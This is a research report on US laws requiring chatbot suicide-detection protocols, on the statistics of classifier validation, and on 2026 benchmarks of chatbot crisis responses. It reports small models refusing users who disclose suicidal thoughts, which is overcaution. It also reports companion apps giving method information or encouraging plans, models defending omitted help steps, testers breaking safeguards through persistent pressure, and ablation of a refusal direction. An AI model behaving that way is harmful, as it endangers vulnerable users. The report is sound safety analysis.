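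A clinician who reads a transcript judges what the words suggest, which may differ from what the person feels, and can't ask follow-up questions as an interviewer could. A classifier that matched the raters perfectly would reproduce their mistakes and still miss anyone who never mentioned their suicidal thoughts. A system that only sorts conversations into flagged and unflagged measures suicidal ideation only in a loose sense, and one that graded severity would come closer.

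California requires operators to measure suicidal ideation, and Oregon requires them to detect ideation or intent in what the user writes. Neither law requires them to predict whether the user will later act, which is harder. Hanson is right that there is no known scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting someone's intent to harm themselves outside strict clinical settings. Even the clinical scales mostly fail at prediction, so a court that required it would leave operators with no method to use.

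### Following expert consensus

The third reading is the least demanding: operators comply if they design the protocol with qualified experts and follow published clinical advice. One argument for this reading is that medicine has never limited "evidence-based" to numerical tests, and clinicians routinely combine research with professional judgement. Experts are also the right people to decide which statements count as ideation and what a chatbot should do next. An operator can consult them before it has any users, when it has no conversations to test on.

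Oregon's law counts against this reading, because it requires "evidence-based methods" for detection but "clinical best practices and expertise" for the follow-up. Legislators probably wouldn't have used both phrases if they thought they meant the same thing. Connecticut also uses the second phrase for the operator's response, according to Hanson. A more practical objection is that expert advice has no error rate. Even if a panel agrees on an excellent list of warning signs, the classifier may miss half of them.

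The second reading seems the strongest for detection, but it depends on the other two. Experts have to write the definitions that raters apply, and screening questions can check a flag before anyone treats it as a case. A court might accept less from a small company, particularly in the law's first years. An operator that had named its advisers but never tested its detector would be harder to defend.

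### How to build and test a classifier

Developers start with labelled data, which are conversations that people have read and marked using a written guide. The guide has to specify whether a passive wish to be dead counts as suicidal ideation, how to treat song lyrics and fiction, and whether raters judge a single message or the whole conversation. Earlier messages may show whether a user who writes "I can't do this any more" is talking about an essay or about staying alive.

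Conversations suitable for training are hard to obtain. One way to share clinical records under US health-privacy rules is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, but Hanson points out that this often removes the context a model needs to learn from. People who use AI for mental health support may also refuse or withdraw consent to the use of their data, which could leave the training set without the people the system is supposed to find.

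Several raters should label each conversation separately. One good model is *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, which examined a test called VERA-MH. VERA-MH tests chatbots' replies rather than a classifier, but the rating problem is the same. After training and calibration, three of the study's six clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot had taken part. One of the three was always a psychologist, and the others were counsellors or therapists. The simulated users came from only ten profiles, and all six clinicians worked for the same company, Spring Health. An operator should avoid both limits if it can.

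Raw agreement between raters can look better than it is. Suppose two raters read 1,000 messages and each marks 50 as suicidal. They agree on 960 messages, or 96%. But 930 of those are messages that both left unmarked, and they agree on only 30 of the 50 that each marked. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

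Two raters who each marked 5% of the messages at random would agree 90.5% of the time. The observed agreement was 96%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If clinicians agree only this well, a classifier's measured accuracy depends heavily on whose labels the developer uses.

The developer then divides the data into three parts, using the first to train the classifier, the second to choose a threshold, and the third only for the final test. All of one user's messages must go into the same part, or the classifier can score well by recognising that user's style. Choosing the threshold on the test data can also inflate the scores, as probably happened with the ASQ's first results.

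The final test should include real conversations, but true cases are rare in them. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15% of weekly users, a random sample of 10,000 people would include about 15. Developers therefore usually need to add cases, which inflates a common statistic, the share of flags that are correct. If a test set has 1,000 true cases and 1,000 ordinary conversations, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity will flag 900 of the true cases and 10 of the others, so about 99% of its flags will be correct. The developer can truthfully advertise that figure, but it won't hold among ordinary users, because true cases are much rarer there.

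### What the accuracy results cover

Published results measure how chatbots reply much more than how well operators detect suicidal ideation. The scores from Anthropic and October Health mainly grade replies, and Anthropic publishes no error rate for its classifier. Outsiders therefore lack the figures they most need, which are detection sensitivity for explicit statements and for passive ones, in each language and age group.

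Chatbots seem to be weakest at recognizing passive ideation. In one test that Hanson describes, a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately but hadn't thought about how or when. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. This example shows that chatbots can miss passive ideation, but not how often they do.

There is even less evidence on how well detectors work across languages and cultures. Li and colleagues list insufficient cross-cultural validation among the main unresolved problems with using language models to measure psychological states. An operator shouldn't assume that a detector tested on adults writing in English works for a 14-year-old who writes in Spanish slang.

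### Why most flags can be wrong

As with the ASQ, a classifier that seems very accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags when true cases are rare. Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's 1,000,000 weekly users, or 1,500 people, are true cases. The share is OpenAI's estimate, used here only as a plausible figure. A classifier with 90% sensitivity catches 1,350 of them and misses 150.

The other 998,500 users are not cases. With 99% specificity, the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,985 people. It therefore flags 11,335 people, of whom 1,350 are true cases, a positive predictive value of about 12%. If the specificity rises to 99.9%, the false alarms fall to about 1,000 and 57% of the people flagged are true cases.

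That improvement of less than one percentage point is hard to prove. Suppose the operator tests its classifier on 1,000 ordinary conversations and gets no false alarms. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Among a million users, there would then be about 3,000 false alarms and only 1,350 correct flags, so more than two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. To show that a classifier reaches 99.9%, the operator needs to test it on many thousands of ordinary conversations.

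False alarms also build up over time. If a classifier with 99% specificity made its errors at random, about 41% of users who were never at risk would get at least one mistaken referral within a year. At 99.9% specificity, the figure would be 5%. Real errors aren't random, so they would probably affect a smaller group of people repeatedly, such as novelists and fans of sad songs.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. A small notice with a helpline number does little harm to a novelist flagged by mistake, so an operator can reasonably accept eight or nine false alarms in every ten flags in order to catch more people at risk. A mistaken message to a parent or a locked conversation does much more harm, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for the notice and a higher one for anything intrusive.

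Screening questions could help with the second step. Suppose the chatbot asked all 11,335 flagged users the ASQ questions, and the questions worked as they did in their original study. About 1,310 of the true cases would screen positive, along with about 1,240 of the others. The share of correct flags would rise from 12% to 51%, and the questions would miss only about 40 true cases. This assumes that everyone answers truthfully and that the questions and the classifier make unrelated mistakes, and neither is likely. Even so, a classifier followed by questions is probably the closest a chatbot can come to what clinicians mean by screening.

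### Why referral counts can't be compared

The same arithmetic undermines the number California asks operators to report. The table compares three imaginary operators, each with an identical group of a million weekly users that includes 1,500 true cases. Each operator shows one referral notice to every user it flags.

| Operator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases caught | Cases missed | Wrongly flagged | Referrals in a week | Share of flags that are right |
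|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 11,335 | 12% |
| B | 90% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 150 | 999 | 2,349 | 57% |
| C | 50% | 99% | 750 | 750 | 9,985 | 10,735 | 7% |

Operators A and B reach the same number of people at risk, but A reports nearly five times as many referrals. Over a year, that would be about 589,000 against 122,000. A journalist would be wrong to conclude from this that A's product is more dangerous or that A cares more about its users.

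The comparison between A and C is more worrying because C misses five times as many people as A, yet its count is only 5% lower. False alarms make up most of both totals, so an operator could let its detector deteriorate badly without much change in the published number.

The count is also a poor measure of how many users are suicidal, which is part of what the California Department of Public Health hopes to learn from it. If the number of true cases among A's users doubled to 3,000, its weekly referrals would rise by only 12%, and a slight change in the threshold could easily hide that increase. Products also differ in how often they repeat their notices, which distorts the figures further.

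An operator that knows its error rates can do better, and here the word "measuring" starts to make sense. It can estimate the true share of users at risk with a standard correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For operator A, that is (1.1335% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which recovers the true figure of 0.15%. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. A would estimate about 380 people at risk if it wrongly believed that rate to be 1.1%, and about 2,600 if it believed 0.9%. The correction is useful only when the operator has tested its classifier on a very large number of ordinary conversations.

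California could make the reports far more informative by asking operators for sensitivity, specificity and the number of people flagged, alongside the number of notices. The law's current list of permitted contents has no obvious place for these figures, except perhaps in the description of the protocol. Operators are free to publish them on their own websites.

### What a validation file should contain

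No chatbot law defines the evidence an operator must keep for its general protocol. The nearest model is the written risk assessment that Adam's Law will require for children from July 2027. According to the text on CalMatters, the operator must summarise its test results and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. It must also describe any tests of its own, or justify having none, and identify the experts who helped it develop new methods. A defensible file for a suicide detector would include at least these items:

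- **Definitions.** The file gives the raters' guide in full. It states which grades of ideation count and whether self-harm without intent to die is included.
- **Conversations.** It records where the test conversations came from, when people wrote them, how many are real, and how the operator chose them.
- **Raters.** It gives their number, qualifications and employer, and how well they agreed before discussing their differences.
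- **Error rates.** Sensitivity appears separately for explicit and passive ideation and for each language and age group. Specificity comes from ordinary traffic. Every figure has a margin of error.
- **Threshold.** The operator explains who chose it and why, and how many missed cases and false alarms it expects per million users.
- **Checks in service.** Reviewers regularly read samples of flagged conversations and of those just below the threshold.
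- **Versions.** The file links each result to a particular model and classifier, and states which changes require a new test.

The checks in service are the easiest item to neglect. In the example above, operator A's nearly 989,000 unflagged users include the 150 it missed, about one in 6,600, so a reviewer reading unflagged conversations at random would almost never find one. Conversations that scored just below the threshold are a much better place to look, although reviewing them won't reveal cases the classifier scored close to zero.

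Human review of flags can also supply new labels. AB 1988, a 2026 California bill, would have paused the chatbot's replies in some cases until a human moderator had read the crisis statement in context and documented a decision, according to an analysis by the state legislature. An operator could use such decisions to count how many of its flags were right, but not to identify the users it had missed.

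Operators can use an existing format for the file. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) cites CHART, a reporting guideline for studies of chatbot health advice, and K-Bench, a clinically calibrated benchmark for mental health conversations. A public benchmark makes results easier to compare, but developers can also train on it, so a good score needs support from results on conversations the developer has never seen.

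A two-person start-up can't pay clinicians to rate thousands of conversations. It could buy a classifier and rely on the supplier's figures, but those figures come from the supplier's test conversations, perhaps with adults using a general assistant. Conversations on a role-playing app for young people would contain far more fictional deaths and different slang. The start-up would still need to run a smaller test on its own users' conversations and record what it changed as a result.

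## How do chatbots behave when tested, and where do they fail?

In tests from 2026, leading chatbots almost always pointed to outside help when users said plainly that they wished to be dead or were thinking of suicide. Chatbots did much worse when users only hinted at such thoughts, refused help, or talked to a companion app's fictional characters. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated conversations, so its reliability depends on how researchers simulate the users and score the replies.

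### How a multi-turn test works

Researchers begin with profiles of imaginary users. Each profile gives an age, a history, a level of suicide risk and a way of talking about it, either open or guarded. A language model plays the user and talks with the chatbot being tested, usually for ten to twenty exchanges. A model judge scores the transcript against a rubric of good and bad behaviours. Clinicians score some of the same transcripts so that researchers can check how often the judge's scores match the clinicians' scores.

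A simulated user can react to the chatbot's replies. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), simulated users talk with nine chatbots for up to ten turns, and a conversation ends early if the testing software marks it complete. Other researchers send every chatbot the same fixed lines. This makes the chatbots easier to compare but the conversations less realistic, because real people don't refuse help ten times in a set wording.

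*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* examines VERA-MH, a test whose rubric covers whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks the user directly about it, guides the user to human care, supports them without reinforcing suicidal thinking, and respects the limits of an AI. The chatbot's worst single behaviour on each point decides its rating, even if its other replies are good.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority view. These are good figures, but serious mistakes are still possible. The three clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the judgments, and their most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst. The four models that served as judges caught between 77% and 85% of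 the behaviour that clinicians rated as having high potential for harm.

The main judge's errors largely cancelled out, so it gave the worst rating about as often as the clinicians did (21.8% of cases versus 23.9%). A model judge is therefore much better at comparing chatbots over many conversations than at deciding whether a single conversation was dangerous.

The simulated users are probably the weaker part. Clinicians rated the realism of their communication 3 out of 5, and some found it repetitive. The researchers had told each simulated user how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched that instruction only 36.5% of the time. The test may therefore not show how chatbots treat guarded users, because the simulated users may not be reliably guarded.

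*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) compared its simulated users with 50 conversations between real users and a chatbot, and found that the language overlapped substantially. But the studies those conversations came from had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison leaves out people in crisis, the users who matter most here.

### Companion apps and general assistants

Most tests send messages to a language model through a programming interface, bypassing the app that people use. MIRROR-Eval, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI, instead used the public versions of six products. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*.

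A language model played six users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each user had passive suicidal thoughts but no plan in one version (ideation) and an explicit plan in the other (planning). The researchers tested eight product configurations, three of which were Character.AI characters called Best Friend, Therapist and Bully Cheerleader. They ran ten conversations for every combination of user, version and configuration.

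The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones. The harmful ones include shaming the user, agreeing that their situation is hopeless, discouraging professional help, and giving information about methods. One reply can receive several flags. Liao and colleagues classed a conversation as high-intensity harm if it had five or more flags.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags | Average flags at ideation, then planning |
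|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% | 12.2, then 17.9 |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% | 14.8, then 19.7 |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% | 10.6, then 21.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 8.9, then 15.1 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6.0, then 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | about 5.5, then 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3.0, then 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 across both stages |

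Liao and colleagues group the products into three tiers, with the companion apps and Grok the most harmful, Gemini in the middle, and GPT-5.5 and Claude clearly safer. Even the safer products were each flagged at least once in nearly half of their conversations.

A flag total also doesn't show which behaviours are the most serious. About two-thirds of Grok's flags at the planning stage were for replacing professional care or other people. Claude had the lowest total, but the judge flagged it for method information an average of 0.12 times per planning conversation, while GPT-5.5 had no such flags.

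Liao and colleagues describe the harm from companion apps as "crisis-agnostic", meaning that how safely a chatbot behaved was unrelated to whether it identified the crisis. Harm did vary with the stage of the crisis. Replika's average tripled once the user had a plan, and Best Friend's doubled. In 170 of the 240 planning conversations with companion configurations, the judge found at least one of the three most dangerous behaviours: presenting suicide as attractive or normal, helping a plan along, or giving method information. About 58 contained all three. Gemini and GPT-5.5, by contrast, did better when the danger was explicit.

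The referral rates are the results most relevant to the state laws. General assistants gave a crisis referral in 82.9% of conversations involving suicidal ideation and 96.7% of those involving planning, while companion apps did so in 5.4% and 17.9%. These rates may understate referrals by apps that display a hotline notice outside the chat, because the judge scored only the chatbot's turns. The simulated users were Singaporean and wrote partly in local forms of English, which an American company's detection system may handle badly.

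The biggest weakness of MIRROR-Eval is that nobody compared the judge's ratings with clinicians' ratings of the same transcripts. Six experts reviewed only the rubric's definitions. Two rejected the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps between ideation and planning. The researchers revised the rubric afterwards. They also acknowledge that a single judge may rate some companies' models more favourably, and that it may simply detect more when a conversation becomes explicit.

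The gap between the top and bottom tiers is too wide for ordinary judging errors to explain. The exact percentages are less reliable, and they describe the products as they were in mid-2026.

### What chatbots do after they recognise a crisis

A good response does more than avoid harm. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot does what a clinician would want in a particular conversation. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three messages in nearly all the others.

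Each conversation has its own rubric of about ten criteria, which clinicians weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the rubrics, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. Three model judges vote on whether a reply meets each criterion, and the score is simple:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

If a reply meets two criteria weighted 10 and 6 but misses one weighted 4, it scores 16/20, or 80%. Among 25 models, the best scored 88.4% and the median was 71.4%. The clinicians' own reference answers scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the rubric when writing them, and the chatbots couldn't.

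Current models are evidently better at avoiding bad responses than at actively helping a user in crisis. The median model met about 98% of the criteria on avoiding moralising and 95% of those on avoiding harmful content, but 83% on recognising the crisis, 70% on directing the user to suitable help, and only 46% on calming the situation.

Rein and colleagues then examined only the 36,337 replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis. Of these, 12,824 (35.3%) missed at least one action that the clinician had specified for connecting the user with help. The strongest model missed at least one action in 15.9% of the conversations where it recognised the crisis, and the weakest did so in 69.6%.

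The problem is less serious than the 35.3% suggests. Researchers read 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The chatbots' guidance was mostly generic or incomplete, such as a hotline number without the safety step the clinician wanted. Many of these replies would probably satisfy a law that asks only for a crisis referral.

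The judges probably didn't create the gap, because clinicians who labelled a sample themselves found almost the same rate. But the scores favour long answers, which a person in crisis may not read in full. The top model's replies had a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and adjusting the scores for length moved it from first place to seventh.

K-Bench reported more favourable results. Vowels and colleagues tested 125 configurations of 33 models on 200 cases that covered suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse and users with no risk. Several models scored above 95 out of 100 on handling risk. The benchmark's judge matched the clinicians' agreed answers 94.2% of the time, more often than the clinicians matched one another (89.4%), but pairs of clinicians agreed on the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time.

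Nearly every configuration did well on clinical judgement, where the average score was 99.8. Scores for exploring risk, which means asking how immediate the danger is, what lies behind it and what protects the person, ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. The VERA-MH study found the same weakness in three older models. By its judge's count, they failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe in half of the conversations. The two rubrics differ too much to compare their scores directly.

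### Plain statements and hints

Chatbots seem to fail on passive ideation more because it is worded indirectly than because it is passive. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations, a third of which opened with a plain passive statement, such as a wish to fall asleep and never wake up. Every conversation contained a referral to outside help, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. The test counted any suggestion to contact another person or service as a referral, but nearly all the first referrals named a specific one.

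Users seldom start a conversation with a sentence adapted from a clinical scale. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17, using scenarios clinicians wrote. When the teenager only hinted at suicide risk, the chatbots failed to respond adequately in 52% of cases. Telling the chatbots the user's age and instructing them to put safety first did not change that rate.

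The researchers also examined the reasoning that some models write out before they reply. When a teenager's first message contained a warning sign, the reasoning treated it as a safety concern in 69% of cases. In another 30%, the reasoning mentioned the warning sign without connecting it to any risk, and in only 1% did it leave the sign out.

Mock and colleagues ran several versions of each scenario and counted the scenario as a failure if the chatbot failed in any of them, so the 52% is a share of scenarios, not of conversations. Agreement between their judge and clinicians on whether a response was adequate was only moderate, with an alpha of 0.66 from 58 ratings.

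An older paper, *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), reports a consistent result. The model it tested acknowledged risk in its first reply to 85% of messages about past self-injury, but to only 27% of those about past suicidal thoughts. Newer models have since replaced those tested in 2025, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

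### Refused help and long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but there is little independent evidence that length alone is the cause. In DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer exchanges, though the longer exchanges may have been harder for other reasons. Rein and colleagues tried to measure how replies changed from turn to turn but dropped the analysis because their clinicians' labels for individual turns agreed barely more than expected by chance.

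They also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to provoke a failure. The testers succeeded in 18. This shows that persistent pressure can break one model's safeguards, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens to ordinary users.

In the study of 17 chatbots, the simulated user refused each referral to outside help, up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. Eight of the 17 stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

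More persistence isn't necessarily better. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referrals, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of replies. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. There is no clinical standard for how often a chatbot should try again.

The chatbots rarely tried to find out why the user had refused help. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was standing in the way. The chatbots that stopped soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Suicide-prevention training teaches volunteers to do the opposite. Mock and colleagues also found that when a simulated teenager declined help, chatbots became more likely to encourage emotional dependence or leave it unaddressed. This failure rate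 rose by 17.6 percentage points, but by only 1.6 points when the chatbots had the safety instructions.

Some of the harm that people attribute to long conversations may therefore come from users' resistance, which they have more chances to show in a long conversation. A chatbot can fail in this way as early as its second reply.

Simulations can't show what happens over weeks. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), Chu, Wu and colleagues studied about 47,000 conversational turns between real people and three chatbots. They contrast their study with evaluations such as *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), which scores replies to single crisis messages.

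Chu and colleagues sorted the user's turns into five states, such as distress or a request for help, and the chatbot's turns into seven kinds of reply. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from behaviour to the preferences that would best explain it. The result is a response policy, the probability of each kind of reply in each state:

π(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a)

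Here *s* is the user's state, *a* is a kind of reply, and *Q* is the estimated long-run value of that reply in that state. Replies with a higher value are more likely. The method predicts replies about as well as simple counting overall, but its predictions are more stable in rare situations, which include some of the most serious ones.

The best evidence on how chatbot responses change over time is a controlled study in which 110 people talked with GPT-4.1 each week for four weeks. When users expressed inner distress, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, while the probability that the chatbot set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere rose by about 4 points. Referrals made up a little over a third of these latter responses, so a chatbot can give more referrals while engaging less with the person.

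GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the study covered general distress rather than suicidal crises. The study also can't entirely rule out that users changed what they disclosed. Still, a 20-turn simulation could not have found this drift.

### Characters, instructions and updates

Companion apps add a character to the underlying model. MIRROR-Eval gives some idea of the effect because it tested three Character.AI characters that ran on the same model. Bully Cheerleader averaged 4.6 flags per ideation conversation for shaming the user, while Best Friend had almost none. But when the user had a plan, Best Friend had the most flags of the three for agreeing with harmful beliefs, helping the plan along and giving method information, which made it at least as dangerous as the bully.

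Playing a character may also interfere with recognising risk. The judge found that the Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of ideation conversations, but in only 17% to 28% of planning ones. One would expect the reverse, since a plan should be easier to spot. Three characters can't represent the tens of millions that users have created, and Liao and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is the character, the model's training or another part of the product.

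Operators also steer a model with written instructions. In SAFE-Teen, instructions about teenage users cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and the failure rate on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. But they didn't help when users hinted at suicide, and the rate of failure to respond to self-harm stayed close to 75%. In K-Bench, instructions to behave therapeutically improved the handling of risk in 24 comparisons and worsened it in 37. Weak models gained the most.

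More specific instructions seem to work better. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a protocol, developed with clinicians, for acknowledging a disclosure, checking the user's immediate safety and suggesting support at three levels of concern. The models replied to real social media posts about suicide and self-harm. The protocol significantly reduced the share of replies with at least one problem in 22 of 24 comparisons. Several of these models were small or old, so the strongest models might gain less. The contrast still suggests that operators should tell a model which steps to take, because a general request to be safe is too vague.

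A model update can make an operator's protocol inaccurate if the protocol describes how the old version behaved. The study of refused help included five pairs of consecutive versions, and in all five the newer version stopped making referrals sooner. In two OpenAI model lines, persistence fell by about half. The researchers couldn't explain the change, which may not be harmful in itself.

Those were labelled releases that anyone could test, but Liao and colleagues note that companion apps change their models without public version numbers. So outsiders can't tell whether a test from July still describes the product in December. None of these studies measured an unannounced update directly, which would require running the same test on the same app every few weeks.

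### When recognition leads to no action

Across the general assistants in MIRROR-Eval, recognising a crisis was only weakly associated with fewer harmful replies. The judge credited Grok 4.3, for example, with full recognition in 85% of conversations, but 82.5% of its conversations had five or more harmful flags.

In SAFE-Teen, 66% of replies failed when the chatbot's written reasoning didn't identify the risk. The failure rate was 58% when the reasoning identified the risk but didn't plan every step the rubric required, and 14% when it identified the risk and planned every step. Planning may not explain the whole difference, because cases where the risk is easy to identify may also be easy to handle. In a few cases, the chatbot deliberately planned to skip or postpone a step, nearly always because the teenager had already refused help.

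Rein and colleagues tested whether models omit these steps because they can't identify a better reply. They gave each model its own failed reply and one that met the missed criterion, without saying which was which, and asked which was better to send. In a second round, they showed the model the criterion and asked which reply met it. For 85% of the lost score, the model picked out the reply that met the criterion but had not chosen it as the better one to send.

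Models often defended their omissions, including in about 39% of their explanations on criteria about directing users to help. These explanations may not reveal why a model wrote its original reply, and models tend to favour their own text. But if part of the gap comes from disagreement about what good support is, better detection won't fully close it. Someone would also have to decide whether to apply the clinician's standard, then train or instruct the model accordingly.

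### Refusal and its internal mechanism

A chatbot can also fail by refusing to talk. Safety training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, and they may respond the same way to someone who mentions suicide while seeking support. In Goel and colleagues' tests, the small model Phi-4-mini refused, deflected or gave an empty generic reply to 21% to 28% of the posts, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 9.5% to 19%. Most of the other models hardly ever refused.

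Filters around a model can cause the same failure. Rein and colleagues found that one model's service returned no response in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations with an escalating pattern but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would have scored all of these empty responses as safe.

Goel and colleagues looked for the cause in the smaller models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a language model. They averaged the activations for ordinary harmful requests and for harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a "refusal direction". The models were more likely to refuse when a post's activations lay further along this direction, even though none of the requests used to find it concerned suicide.

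To test whether the direction causes refusals, they removed it while the model was running:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Here *h* is the activation, *d* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and *h′* is the activation with that direction removed. Removing it cut Llama's refusals from 34% to almost none on a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals. Removing a random direction had little effect. These models therefore seem to refuse people who disclose suicidal thoughts partly through the same mechanism that blocks dangerous requests.

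Removing the mechanism raised the share of replies with at least one problem from 48% to 72% for Llama and from 45% to 71% for Phi-4-mini. Both models also became less likely to mention the suicide risk. Telling a model that a post expressed suicidal thoughts generally reduced refusals, but on the Reddit posts four of the eight models gave significantly more problematic replies, often with wrong or irrelevant information about where to find help.

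The clinicians' protocol reduced both refusals and problematic replies. On the same Reddit posts, it cut Phi-4-mini's problematic replies from 45% to 3%. When the researchers added back the part of the refusal direction that the protocol had suppressed, refusals rose from about 2% to 10.5%, but problematic replies stayed below 4%. So besides reducing refusals, the protocol changed what the model wrote when it engaged.

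The researchers ran these causal tests on only two small models, with a language model as judge, and the largest commercial models may work differently. Operators can learn little about safety from a lower refusal rate unless someone also checks the replies.

### Clinical rubrics and published promises

None of these studies scores a chatbot against its own operator's published protocol. SAFE-Teen comes closest, because Mock and colleagues based the instructions they gave the models on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18. But they gave every company's models the same instructions and scored the replies against a rubric developed with clinicians, so their results don't show whether ChatGPT behaves as OpenAI says it does.

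A chatbot can fall short of a clinical standard without breaking its operator's promises. Claude tends to stop offering referrals after one refusal, which might lower its score on a rubric, but Anthropic doesn't promise that Claude will repeat them. Conversely, if an operator promises a hotline notice and it fails to appear, a test through an API won't detect the breach, because the test never loads the part of the product that displays the notice.

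MIRROR-Eval allows a rough comparison between what one operator says its chatbot does and how the chatbot behaved when tested. Replika's blog post describes prepared replies that replace generated text whenever self-harm comes up. In Liao and colleagues' planning conversations, Replika averaged 18 harmful flags, and in one conversation it answered a statement of imminent intent without any referral. These results are hard to reconcile with the blog post, but the post is undated and may no longer describe the product. A filter built for American English may also have missed some of what the simulated Singaporeans wrote.

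A proper test would use the app itself, from a place where the operator's promises apply, and check whether the chatbot behaves as promised. The tester would record everything on the screen as well as the chatbot's words, and save a copy of the protocol that day, since an undated protocol can change without leaving a trace.

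## When does a gap between text and behaviour become a legal claim?

A gap between a chatbot's behaviour and its operator's published protocol supports a legal claim only if the failure breaches a law, and the claimant usually has to prove that it caused an injury. The main options are a suit under the chatbot statute, claims for consumer deception, negligence or a defective product, and action over a false report to the state. SB 243 adds its remedies to those available under other laws, so a claimant can combine several of these.

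An invented case shows how the options differ. A companion app costs $10 a month and has users in several states. On its protocol page, the company promises, "We always show the 988 number when a user mentions suicide." Testers send the app 1,000 messages that express suicidal ideation, each in a separate conversation, and the app shows the number in 70% of them. It shows the number after 582 (97%) of the 600 messages that mention suicide outright, and after 118 (about 30%) of the 400 that express only a wish to be dead or not to wake up. The company's managers see these results and change nothing.

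Three months later, an adult subscriber in California writes on two evenings about not wanting to wake up, and on a third about suicide. The app never shows the number. After the third conversation, the subscriber self-harms and needs hospital treatment.

### Breach of the chatbot statute

To sue under SB 243, a subscriber must show that the operator violated the law and that the violation caused them an "injury in fact". The operator will reply that the law only requires it to maintain a protocol, and that it has one. The law sets no success rate. If every missed message were a violation, every operator would break the law almost immediately, because no detector catches everything.

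The subscriber can point out that the law, in the text on AGORA, requires the protocol to include a notification to any user who expresses suicidal ideation, without the "reasonable efforts" qualifier in New York's law. A court could also take a middle position, based on the ordinary meaning of "maintain". Someone who has to maintain a fire alarm doesn't promise that it will detect every fire, but must repair it when a test shows that it often fails. On this reading, the company's individual misses aren't violations, but its managers' decision to ignore the test results is. This seems the most sensible reading, and it would make an operator's response to its own tests the central evidence.

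The court would also have to decide which success rate matters. If suicidal ideation has its clinical meaning, the passive messages count and the rate is 70%. If the law covers only explicit statements, the rate is 97% and two of the subscriber's three messages would not count.

Washington's law adds the word "implements", so a written protocol alone isn't enough there. But Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires only "reasonable methods" of identifying users at risk, which could excuse occasional misses. In New York, the AI companion itself must contain the protocol, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1701*, so a document that engineers never built into the product presumably wouldn't comply.

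Oregon's law uses the weakest verb, requiring operators only to *have* a protocol. But Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) summarises the duty as one to "maintain and implement" a protocol, and a court might well read it the same way. From July 2027, Adam's Law settles the point for children in California by requiring operators to "implement" their crisis protocol.

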